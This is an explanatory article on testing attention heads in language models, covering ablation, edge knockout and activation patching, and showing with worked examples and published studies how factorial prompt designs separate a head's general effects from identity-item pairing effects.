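# Factorial designs for causal tests of attention heads

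## What a causal test of an attention head does

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that copy information from some places in a text to others. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, commonly test a head by disabling it. If some behaviour of the model weakens, they conclude that the head causes that behaviour. They can also use a factorial design, an experiment long used in agriculture and psychology that varies several conditions together and measures the outcome for each combination. This shows whether disabling the head weakens the behaviour more for some combinations of names, topics and question wordings than for others.

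### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "interpretability" may be split into "interpret" and "ability". The model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To compute these probabilities, it turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feedforward network. The heads move information between positions in the text, and the feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

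Much of the vocabulary for this machinery comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. On their account every position in the text has a running sum, the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector, and every head and every feedforward network then adds a vector to it. For position $i$ and layer $l$:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{head}_i^{l,h} + \text{FFN}_i^{l}$$

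After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a score for each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a head in layer 20 can use something that a head in layer 3 added.

The additive form makes experiments on single heads practical. Each head contributes one term to the sum, so a researcher can delete or replace that term without changing the others in its layer. The layers above then compute from the altered sum, so the effect of the intervention includes everything that changes downstream.

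### Where a head looks and what it writes

An attention head does two mathematically separate jobs. One is to determine how much to read from each position. At each position, the head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. (In the models discussed here, no position can read from a later one.) The softmax function turns these comparisons into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Researchers call this half of the head the query-key (QK) circuit, and they call the table of weights it produces the attention pattern.

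The other job is to write. The head takes the residual-stream vectors at the positions it attends to, multiplies them by a matrix that training has fixed, and adds the weighted total to the stream at the current position. This is the output-value or OV circuit. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole operation in one line:

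$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ determines what the head carries over once it attends there.

Induction heads illustrate how the two circuits work together. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. At the second "Mrs", the QK circuit of an induction head makes the head attend to "Dursley", the token that followed the first "Mrs". The OV circuit then copies information about "Dursley" to the position of the second "Mrs", which raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

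### Why an attention pattern does not show a cause

Attention patterns are easy to plot, but a plot shows only half of what a head does. Early studies read the plots as explanations, assuming that a word mattered if the model attended strongly to it. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) distinguishes the attention map, which anyone can read directly, from the vector that the head moves, whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name. A head can also move very little from a token with a large attention weight. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads sometimes attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches the query, and the vectors they move from such tokens are small.

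Attention plots are harder to interpret in later layers, because the word at a position is no longer a good guide to the information there. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. One head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which looks like noise. But the passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written information about Zambia into the residual stream at the "a". The later head's weight depended on the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. They could not have learned this from the plot, and found it only by changing the text and tracing the earlier head.

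*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the older dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. Two results from 2019 were central to it. Jain and Wallace constructed attention distributions quite unlike the ones their models had learned and got the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often had little effect. Despite these results, attention patterns are still an easy way to find heads worth testing. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) uses them this way to study how models connect cultural identities with cultural items. It picks out heads whose attention patterns separate matching from mismatching prompts and calls them "correlational candidates" until an intervention has tested them.

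### Three interventions

A causal test leaves the text alone, changes something inside the model, and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run.

**Ablation** replaces a component's output with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with its value from another input, to see what changes. The choice of replacement matters because a zero can push the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. In an early systematic study, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set heads to zero one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference to its score, and removing four of those 8 raised it. When they removed many heads together, they could take out up to 20% of the translation model's heads, and up to 40% of the heads in BERT, a model for classifying text, without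 a noticeable drop in performance.

Those experiments measured how many heads a model can spare, not what any one head contributes. A head may contribute even if removing it has only a small effect. Ferrando and colleagues warn that later components may partly make up for a missing head, which is called self-repair.

**Edge knockout** is a narrower intervention that removes a single attention edge, the weight from one position to another. The researcher sets the corresponding score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero. The remaining weights grow because they must still sum to one. For example, suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the word under test, 0.3 to the first token and 0.1 to everything else. After the knockout, these weights become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The head can still attend to the word from other positions. The knockout therefore tests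 whether this particular edge mattered, although the increase in the other weights from the same position slightly complicates the result.

In **activation patching**, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, the donor, and saves a component's output. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, the recipient, and replaces that component's output with the saved one. All later layers recompute using the replacement. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the model would complete the recipient prompt with "Italy", but patching in one activation from a donor prompt changes the completion to "France". The arithmetic is the same as in an ablation that uses a value from another input, but in patching the researcher picks the donor for the specific information it carries.

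All three can show that a head, or one of its routes, affects the output on some prompt. To find out which feature of the prompt the effect depends on, the experimenter also has to vary the prompts.

### Factors, main effects and interactions

Take a gardener with four plots of tomatoes. Two plots get fertiliser and two do not; within each pair, one plot gets regular water and the other stays dry. Fertiliser and water are the *factors*, the conditions that the gardener varies. Each factor has two *levels*, with and without. Each combination of levels is a *cell*. Suppose the yields in kilograms come out like this:

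| | No fertiliser | Fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 | 12 |
| Watered | 20 | 34 |

Fertiliser adds 2 kg on dry soil and 14 kg on watered soil. The *main effect* of a factor is its average effect over the levels of the other factors, so the main effect of fertiliser is (2 + 14) / 2 = 8 kg. Water adds 10 kg without fertiliser and 22 kg with it, so its main effect is 16 kg. The *interaction* is the amount by which one factor's effect changes with the level of the other. It is 12 kg whether calculated from the effects of fertiliser (14 − 2) or water (22 − 10). If the two effects had added up, the plot with both would have yielded 22 kg and the interaction would have been zero.

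A gardener who tried fertiliser only on watered plots would correctly report a gain of 14 kg, but might credit all of it to the fertiliser when it came from combining fertiliser with water. To find that out, the gardener needs to compare plots with neither treatment, water alone, fertiliser alone, and both.

The gardener suspects that a soil fungus helps the plants take up fertiliser when the ground is wet, and tests this by adding a third factor: killing the fungus in a second set of four plots. If every yield falls by 5 kg, the fungus helped tomatoes in general, and the interaction is still 12 kg. If instead the yields are 10, 12, 20 and 24 kg, only the plot with both water and fertiliser has lost yield, and the interaction has fallen from 12 kg to 2 kg. Killing the fungus hurt the crop in both cases, but only the second result supports the gardener's theory.

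Attention heads can produce the same confusion. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a one-layer model that raises the probability of two idioms, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit determines only how strongly "in" or "at" attends back to "keep", and the OV circuit determines only how attending to "keep" changes the probabilities of "mind" and "bay". A head that promotes both idioms must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Testing only the two real idioms would suggest that the head matches prepositions to nouns. Testing the two wrong combinations as well would show that it doesn't. Elhage and colleagues left open how far this limit persists in larger models, where heads in later layers can use the output of heads in earlier ones.

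### Identity, item and context

One prompt in Floro and Benedetto's study tests whether a model pairs a cultural practice with a person from that culture. A festival wants a presenter to speak on Feng Shui, and two equally experienced people are available. The model has to choose between (a) the Chinese person, (b) the Caucasian American and (c) "Either could be chosen". The scenario comes from N4, Wang and colleagues' (2025) set of test questions on cultural appropriation. N4 counts (a) as the right answer because Feng Shui has a cultural tie to the Chinese candidate. Floro and Benedetto report that language models usually pick (c). Their experiment does not depend on whether a festival should choose its speakers this way.

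The prompt has three parts that a researcher can vary. The *identity* is the person, group or entity that the prompt names, here the Chinese person. The *item* is the thing that may or may not belong with that identity, here Feng Shui. The festival, the equal experience, the wording of the question and the three lettered options are the *context*. If cryptocurrency trading replaces Feng Shui, the benchmark's right answer becomes (c), even though the two candidates are the same. Replacing the Chinese person with someone who has no tie to Feng Shui removes the reason for choosing either candidate, even with the topic unchanged. The tie depends on the combination of identity and item, just as the extra 12 kg of tomatoes depended on the combination of fertiliser and water.

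Suppose a researcher ablates a head and the probability of (a) goes down. The head may have linked the identity to the item, but it may instead have raised the chances of "the Chinese person" whatever the topic was, or helped with lettered options of any kind. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had connected with choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, and none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. Their best guess is that it copies whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Ablating a head like that could well lower the probability of (a) in the festival prompt, even though the head has nothing to do with Chinese culture. Other heads do several unrelated things. One in the same model attends between the two halves of a year such as 1776, between the pieces of a long word, and from one line break to the previous one.

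A factorial test treats the attention head as an additional factor with two levels, "intact" and "ablated". The researcher measures the model's answers at both levels in every cell of the design. If ablating the head changes the answer, these measurements can help show which part of the prompt the effect depends on.

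## What a single-factor ablation leaves open

If a researcher varies only one factor, whether the head is intact or ablated, and ablation weakens the behaviour, the head contributed to the behaviour on those prompts. But heads that do quite different things can produce the same drop.

### Three heads, one drop

This example and its numbers are invented. A radio programme needs a guest to talk about rosin, the resin that violinists rub on their bows. A violinist and an accountant are available, and a language model has to choose the violinist, the accountant or "either". Other versions of the prompt replace the violinist with a baker, rosin with sourdough, or both. The accountant appears in every version, so the two factors are the identity (violinist or baker) and the item (rosin or sourdough). Violinist-rosin and baker-sourdough are match prompts, and the other two combinations are mismatch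 prompts.

The score is the log-odds of choosing the named person (the violinist or the baker) over "either":

$$\text{score} = \ln \frac{P(\text{named person})}{P(\text{either})}$$

A score of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely. At 2.0 the named person is about 7.4 times as likely as "either", and below zero "either" is the likelier answer. The researcher measures every cell with the model intact, then with each of three heads ablated in turn:

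| Cell | Intact | Head A ablated | Head B ablated | Head C ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist, rosin | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Violinist, sourdough | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Baker, rosin | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Baker, sourdough | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the violinist-rosin prompts, each ablation causes a drop of 0.5. A researcher who ran only those prompts would reach the same conclusion about all three heads, probably that each one links violinists to rosin, although only one of them does.

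To see which, start with the model's preference for violinists, whatever the topic. This is the average violinist score minus the average baker score. In the intact model it is

$$\frac{2.0 + 0.6}{2} - \frac{-0.4 + 1.0}{2} = 1.3 - 0.3 = 1.0$$

With head A ablated, the preference for violinists is (1.5 + 0.1)/2 − (0.1 + 1.5)/2 = 0, so head A was the whole source of that preference.

The pairing effect is the average score on match prompts minus the average on mismatch prompts. Each person and each topic appears once on both sides, so a liking for violinists or for rosin cancels out. In the intact model it is

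$$\frac{2.0 + 1.0}{2} - \frac{0.6 + (-0.4)}{2} = 1.5 - 0.1 = 1.4$$

(Subtracting one difference from the other, as in the tomato example, gives 2.8. This is the same interaction on a scale twice as large.) Ablating head B cuts the pairing effect to (1.5 + 0.5)/2 − (1.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4. Ablating A or C leaves it at 1.4. Head C lowers every cell by the same amount, so only the overall average changes:

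| | Intact | Head A ablated | Head B ablated | Head C ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four cells | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Preference for violinists | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Preference for rosin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairing effect | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The violinist-rosin score of 2.0 is the sum of three parts: 0.8 for the overall average, 0.5 for being a violinist (half the preference of 1.0) and 0.7 for being a match (half the pairing effect of 1.4). Each ablation reduces a different part by 0.5. Someone who sees only the sum cannot tell which part shrank, however many violinist-rosin prompts they run.

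Adding a second cell is not enough to identify a head that pairs people with topics. Suppose the researcher keeps the violinist and compares rosin with sourdough. The gap is 1.4 in the intact model and stays at 1.4 without A or C, but falls to 0.4 without B. A head that responds only to the topic could produce the same drop. For example, suppose head D favours the named person whenever the topic is rosin and "either" whenever it is sourdough. Ablating D would give 1.5, 1.1, −0.9 and 1.5 across the four prompts, and the two violinist values match those for B. Only the baker prompts distinguish a head that pairs people with topics from one that reacts to rosin. Keeping rosin and comparing the violinist with the baker doesn't isolate B either, because that gap falls from 2.4 to 1.4 whether the researcher ablates A or B.

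Even with four cells, the researcher can't tell whether head C helps the model commit to a named person when "either" is an available answer, or does something so basic that the model answers every question worse without it. All four prompts ask the same question in the same format, so they would have to vary the context to find out.

### General damage

Heads like C occur in practice. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied a failure in prompts that put worked examples before the real question. Each example was a short description with a label, such as "dog" after a line about barking and fetching sticks. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", models answered "cat" for a description of a dog. Pythia-1B, a small research model with 128 attention heads, got none of these questions right, compared with 56% when the examples had a balanced mix of labels.

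To find the heads responsible, Liu used activation patching. The donor was a control prompt with the same final question and balanced labels, and the recipient was the prompt with eight "cat" labels. Liu measured the share of the lost probability of "dog" that each patch restored:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{all cat}}}{P_{\text{control}} - P_{\text{all cat}}}$$

The best single head restored 16.7% and the best four together restored 87.6%. But when Liu set heads to zero, the probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy on the control prompts also fell. Liu concludes that the heads promote labels in general, so the restoration results don't show that these four heads cause the error.

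Patching and ablation gave different results because they test different things. Patching brings in information from a prompt where the model does better, so it shows that the heads can carry the right label to the output, but not that they produced the wrong one. Liu suggests that other routes through the model compensate when these heads are missing. The paper is also inconsistent about which heads were ablated, which makes the contrast harder to interpret. The results section describes ablating heads chosen by direct logit attribution, which projects a head's output onto the scores for "cat" and "dog", whereas the discussion refers to the four patched heads. Only one of those four is among the top two heads by attribution.

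Either kind of prompt would have been misleading alone. The fall in accuracy on the control prompts suggests that the heads distinguish dogs from cats, while nothing improves on the all-"cat" prompts, which suggests that the heads play no part in the error. Even with both kinds, some doubt remains, because general damage from the ablation could have cancelled out a real reduction in the error.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports a case in which most of the drop in accuracy came from general damage to the model. Xu tested four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each. For every task, Xu selected heads whose attention patterns seemed to suit it, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. One task was to continue an ordered sequence such as the days of the week. On this task, ablating the five selected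 heads in OLMo 1B lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, to zero.

This large drop is weaker evidence than it looks because all five heads were in the first layer. When Xu instead ablated five random heads from that layer, accuracy fell by an average of 57.5 points over ten draws. So removing almost any five heads there would have caused about 70% of the original drop, probably because later layers rely on the first layer's processing of the input. The selected heads may still do something special, but the evidence for it is the remaining 23 points. That figure is also hard to interpret, since accuracy had already reached zero and could not fall further.

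### Preferences that look like knowledge

Heads A and D also have real counterparts, in research on prompts that contradict something a model learned in training. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" or recall "Apple". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, repeated the false answer about 96% of the time.

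Two heads in its last two layers suppressed the false answer. Ablating both reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues also multiplied each head's attention from the final position to the false word by five, which raised the share from 4% to 50%. They multiplied the weights after the softmax, so the weights no longer had to sum to one and the heads had a stronger effect than they could in an ordinary run. In Pythia 6.9B, a larger model, doing the same to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

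Ortu and colleagues found that these heads worked by lowering the score of "Google", with little direct support for "Apple". The first sentence was false in every one of their prompts, so their experiment left open whether the heads lowered the score of "Google" because it was false or because the prompt had just mentioned it.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing cells by replacing the false statement with the true one. The prompt first stated that Apple developed the iPhone, then asked for the same sentence again. If the heads act against falsehoods, strengthening them should now make little difference, whereas if they act against repetition, it should make the model worse at giving a true answer that is already in the prompt.

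GPT-2 got worse, giving the true answer less than 90% of the time with attention multiplied by five and less than 70% with it multiplied by ten. Pythia 6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, mostly answering "the" or "also" when it failed. Changing random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 had little effect on the original prompts at these strengths, so the shift probably did not come from altering attention in general. The two heads discourage the model from copying a word it has just read, which raises the share of factual answers only when that word is false. In the terms of the radio example, they respond to the item regardless of whether it belongs with the identity.

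Another flaw in the prompts was that many product names began with the maker's name. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, sorted the GPT-2 prompts by subject and found that cars and computers made up over half of them. Products in these categories tend to have names like "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007", so a model can answer "Honda" by copying the first word of the product's name, without remembering who makes it. With the two heads strengthened, factual answers outnumbered false ones in only three categories: cars, computers, and internet and telecoms.

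Campregher and colleagues measured this by splitting the prompts according to whether the subject contained the answer, as it did in 62% of GPT-2's prompts. With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the factual answer on 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the rest, where it often gave neither of the two answers. The overall figure of about 53% averages two very different results. The gap was much smaller in Pythia 6.9B, where strengthening the heads raised factual answers from about 30% to about 40% even on prompts that didn't contain the answer. So some of the original effect remains when the model can't copy the answer from the subject's name, though in GPT-2 much less of it remains than the overall figure suggested.

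### Effects that depend on the context

Even when a head affects the answer for the right reason, the effect may hold only for one wording. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" at the start of the prompt with other words, and separately turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). They used a cleaned set of prompts, after finding that GPT-2 had learned the right answer to only 5,179 of the original 10,000. They call their intervention an ablation, but in GPT-2 it is the same fivefold strengthening of two heads.

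The table gives factual answers as a share of all answers that were either factual or the false answer in the prompt. The last column is the change in the log-odds of a factual answer over a false one, calculated from their counts. Their paper does not report this change.

| Opening of the prompt | Factual, heads normal | Factual, heads strengthened | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 1.9% | 30.8% | 3.14 |
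| Fact Check | 3.4% | 32.1% | 2.60 |
| Verify | 4.3% | 42.7% | 2.82 |
| Redefine | 5.0% | 46.1% | 2.79 |
| Validate | 6.3% | 50.2% | 2.71 |
| Assess | 6.4% | 49.1% | 2.65 |
| Redefine, then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% | 2.76 |

The last column suggests that the heads have about the same effect whichever opening word is used, although Dotsinski and colleagues conclude from the percentages that the effect depends largely on that word. Strengthening the heads added between 2.6 and 3.1 to the log-odds in every row, and the largest change was for "Review", which ended with the fewest factual answers. Most of the spread in the results comes from the model's starting log-odds, which differ by opening word.

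The question format looks like the biggest exception, but its effect is close to the middle of the range. A researcher who had tested only "Redefine" prompts would have estimated the heads' effect on the log-odds well but predicted poorly how often the model would answer correctly. The 94% also overstates the intervention's success, because it excludes about 1,400 of the 4,329 answers in that cell that were neither factual nor the false one. Counting them lowers the factual share to 64%.

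Campregher and colleagues varied sentence structure by writing both the statement and the unfinished sentence in three styles: a plain form, a "Consider iPhone. It was developed by…" form, and a "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by…" form. They tested all nine combinations at several strengths of the same two heads. When the statement used the "Many people know" form and the unfinished sentence was plain, multiplying attention by five raised factual answers from 1,928 to 6,988 out of 10,000. When both used the "Many people know" form, it raised them from 10 to 2,990.

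In log-odds of the factual answer over any other, the first change is about 2.3 and the second about 6.1, so the smaller increase is the larger effect. This is a real interaction, and it makes sense for heads that discourage copying. A model is more likely to copy when the second sentence mirrors the first, so the heads have more copying to prevent. The best multiplier also varied, from ten when the two sentences had the same structure to five when they differed.

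Some heads have opposite effects in different contexts, so averaging across contexts may show no effect. Campregher and colleagues describe a head in layer 24 of Pythia 6.9B that supports the false answer when the answers are places and the true one when they are languages. Over the whole dataset, its average contribution to the difference between the two answers' scores is 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts. This evidence comes from direct logit attribution, so it does not show whether ablating the head has the same opposing effects. If it does, the head would appear irrelevant in an ablation scored on the full dataset.

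### Effects that depend on the model

GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B both seemed to have a few heads that could change whether the model stated a fact or a falsehood. Dotsinski and colleagues tried to repeat the finding in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B. They found one head that strongly favoured the false answer, but no head that favoured the factual answer about as strongly. They switched that first head off and, separately, multiplied attention by five in the two heads that most supported the factual answer. Both interventions were only mildly effective, and factual answers rose from 15% to 22%, a change of about 0.5 in log-odds, compared with 2.8 in GPT-2.

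This may mean that Llama spreads the work over many heads, or that the method for picking heads failed. Dotsinski and colleagues selected heads by their direct contribution to the answer's score, a measure they suspect is less reliable in larger models. Ablating badly chosen heads gives little evidence about specialisation.

Xu's study gives a broader comparison between models. One of its tasks uses sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", which should end with "Anna". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had identified several types of head for this task. Previous-token heads attend to the word just before the current one. Name-mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to "Anna" and copy it. S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name, "Tom", and make it a less likely answer. Xu looked for these types and for induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE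 1B-7B, then ablated each group. (OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only part of its feedforward network for any one token.) These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

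Before any ablation, all three models favoured the right name over the wrong one on more than 99% of the prompts. Removing previous-token heads almost destroyed this behaviour in Pythia but improved the score in the other two models. Testing only Pythia would have given strong evidence that the behaviour depends on these heads, which is wrong for OLMo.

Accuracy alone also doesn't explain OLMoE's gain of 26 points. The model started at 58.6%, but it hardly ever favoured the wrong name. Its errors came from ranking some other word, such as "the", above both names. The gain must therefore have come almost entirely from those words no longer outranking the right name, and has little to do with choosing between Anna and Tom. By contrast, ablating the S-inhibition heads left OLMoE's accuracy unchanged but reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 on the model's internal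 scale of scores, so these heads do affect the choice between the names.

Xu concludes that the recipe carries over from model to model but the circuit (the set of heads that performs the task) does not, and that no two of the twelve task-model combinations have the same leading group of heads with a similar effect. That last claim is a little too strong. On a task about who lives in which city, previous-token heads were the leading group in both OLMo and OLMoE. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 32 points from 79% in OLMo and by 38 points from 91% in OLMoE, a loss of about two-fifths in each case. Xu also had only one trained copy of each model, so we don't know whether retraining the same model would produce the same leading group. Still, the overall lesson that researchers should test the heads again in each new model seems right.

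Ablation also improved accuracy on the city task, where a typical prompt reads "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". Xu selected heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the right city. In Pythia, ablating the five best candidates raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and ablating each one alone also improved it. Four of the five attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, and Xu thinks this was interfering with the task. In OLMo, Xu used the same method to select five heads, of which three helped the task, one hindered it and one had almost no effect. Ablating all five together lowered accuracy by 27 points, but that result alone doesn't reveal that one of them was hindering the task.

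### When one factor is enough

Single-factor ablation is still useful when the researcher only wants to know what happens on one kind of prompt. An engineer who wants to shrink a translation model needs to know whether it translates as well without a certain head, and Michel and colleagues' experiments answer that kind of question. The engineer doesn't need to know whether the head pairs words, favours some of them or keeps other parts of the model working.

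A single-factor ablation can also be enough to refute a claim. If a model still pairs violinists with rosin when head B is ablated, then the claim that it needs B to do so is false. B may still play a part normally, because backup heads may have taken over during the ablation.

The most common good use of single-factor ablation is screening. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and testing each of them in all four cells of the radio example would take 576 ablation runs. Testing every head on only the violinist-rosin prompts takes 144, and testing the best five in the other three cells adds 15. The shortlist can be quite dependable. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports that the five heads in GPT-2 with the largest effects on one set of prompts also beat 1,000 random selections on a separate set, but the evidence that they were specific to that task was weak (p = 0.078,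 then 0.274 in a larger rerun).

A screen on violinist-rosin prompts alone would keep A, B, C and D, since ablating any one of them lowers the score by 0.5. Adding baker-sourdough prompts makes the screen much more selective with little extra work. Ablating B or C lowers the score on those prompts too, whereas ablating A or D raises it from 1.0 to 1.5. Keeping only heads whose ablation lowers the score for both matches therefore excludes any head that favours violinists or rosin. The researcher then needs the mismatch prompts to tell B from C.

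Looking at the two sets of results separately is better than averaging them, because averaging would make a head that helps with one and hinders the other appear to do nothing. The final test should also use new prompts. When a head is shortlisted for a large drop, part of that drop is probably due to luck, so its effect is likely to be smaller the next time.

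## Building prompts that cross identity, item and context

After a screen, the researcher has a few heads and several possible explanations for each. To tell those explanations apart, the researcher needs prompts with the right combinations of identities, items and contexts. A short equation shows which sets of prompts cancel the model's preferences and which leave them in the result.

### The three-factor model

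Let $Y_{ijk}$ be the score on a prompt with identity $i$, item $j$ and context $k$. In the radio example, the score is the log-odds of the named person over "either". Any such score is a sum of eight parts:

$$Y_{ijk} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + (\alpha\beta)_{ij} + (\alpha\gamma)_{ik} + (\beta\gamma)_{jk} + (\alpha\beta\gamma)_{ijk}$$

Here $(\alpha\beta)_{ij}$ is a single number for each combination of identity and item, not the product of $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$. Every effect is a departure from an average, so each set of effects sums to zero over the levels of any of its factors.

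| Term | Meaning for a prompt about a violinist and rosin |
|---|---|
| $\mu$, grand mean | The average score over all prompts |
| $\alpha_i$, identity | How much more the model favours the named person when that person is a violinist, whatever the topic or question |
| $\beta_j$, item | How much rosin as a topic pushes the model towards naming someone, whoever it is |
| $\gamma_k$, context | How much this scenario and question format push the model towards naming someone |
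| $(\alpha\beta)_{ij}$, identity by item | What the violinist and rosin add together, beyond their separate effects |
| $(\alpha\gamma)_{ik}$, identity by context | How much the preference for violinists changes with the question |
| $(\beta\gamma)_{jk}$, item by context | How much the effect of rosin changes with the question |
| $(\alpha\beta\gamma)_{ijk}$, all three | How much the link between violinists and rosin changes with the question |

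These terms can reproduce any set of scores exactly, so the equation requires no assumptions about how the model works. A researcher who leaves out some combinations can't calculate every term and so has to make assumptions.

The researcher runs every prompt with a head intact and again with it ablated, then checks which terms changed. In the radio example, ablating head A changed only the identity effect, ablating head B changed only the identity-by-item interaction, and ablating head C changed either the grand mean or the context effect.

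### What pairs, squares and rotations isolate

If we hold the context fixed for now, its effect becomes part of the average, each interaction with context becomes part of the matching term without context, and we can drop the subscript $k$.

The cheapest comparison is a *pair*: two prompts with the same item and different identities. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$Y_{1j} - Y_{2j} = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + \left[(\alpha\beta)_{1j} - (\alpha\beta)_{2j}\right]$$

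The average and the item effect cancel, but the preference for one identity over the other does not. In the radio example, the match prompt scores 2.4 higher than the mismatch prompt for rosin but only 0.4 higher for sourdough, because the preference for violinists adds 1.0 to the pairing effect in the first pair and subtracts 1.0 in the second. A researcher who tested only sourdough might conclude that the model barely connects it with bakers.

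A *square* crosses two identities with two items, so that each identity appears once in a match and once in a mismatch:

$$\frac{Y_{11} + Y_{22}}{2} - \frac{Y_{12} + Y_{21}}{2} = 2(\alpha\beta)_{11}$$

Each $\alpha$ and each $\beta$ appears with both signs and cancels, leaving only the pairing effect. This effect equals the average of the two pair differences, (2.4 + 0.4)/2 = 1.4.

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tests language models with such squares. In one, Ali has a piano in front of him and turns either left or right, and the piano ends up either to his right or to his left. Each ending fits only one of the turns. A model gets full marks only if it rates each ending as more likely after the turn that fits it. A model whose ratings don't depend on which way Ali turns scores 50%, so a general bias toward the word "left" doesn't raise its score.

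A square needs only two prompts if the items are possible answers rather than words in the prompt, because each prompt then gives a score for both items. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told models that "doctor" meant "forest", asked for a word related to "doctor", and measured how much the ordinary link between doctors and hospitals still interfered. The score was the log-probability of "forest" minus that of "hospital". Wang compared it with the score on a prompt that gave the same definition to a bland word such as "class". This comparison cancels any general preference for "hospital" and any tendency of "doctor" to make both answers more likely.

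In a *rotation*, every item has one matching identity and one substitute, and every identity serves equally often in both roles. Suppose that a beekeeper joins the violinist and the baker, with swarming as the third topic. The numbers are invented, with a pairing effect of 1.4 for every topic:

| Topic | Match | Substitute | Preference for the match over the substitute | Pairing effect | Measured difference |
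|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosin | Violinist | Baker | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Sourdough | Baker | Beekeeper | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Swarming | Beekeeper | Violinist | −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | | | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The average is right, but all three differences are wrong. Someone who looked at each one separately would think the model had learned much more about rosin than about swarming, but the spread comes entirely from its preferences among the three people. The average also depends on keeping all three items. If the researcher drops swarming because its difference is small, the average of the other two rises to 1.8, of which 0.4 is preference.

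Floro and Benedetto rotate 77 cultural identities over 66 items in 1,694 prompts. Crossing every identity with every item would take at least 5,082 prompts.

For a simpler comparison, take 20 identities that each have one matching item, and a single context:

| Design | Prompts | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Match prompts only | 20 | No preferences and no general effects |
| Pairs with one fixed substitute | 40 | The model likes the substitute as much as it likes the 20 identities on average |
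| Rotation | 40 | The set stays complete, and every identity serves equally often in both roles |
| Ten squares | 40 | Each identity is unrelated to its partner's item |
| Full crossing | 400 | All 380 mismatches make sense and are real mismatches |

Squares seem the best default. They use 40 prompts, as two of the other designs do, but cancel preferences ten times instead of once for the whole set. A rotation is easier to build when some identities have several items and others only one, or when the researcher wants to try many substitutes for each item. Full crossing is worth the extra prompts when the researcher wants to study the preferences themselves, because it measures each one.

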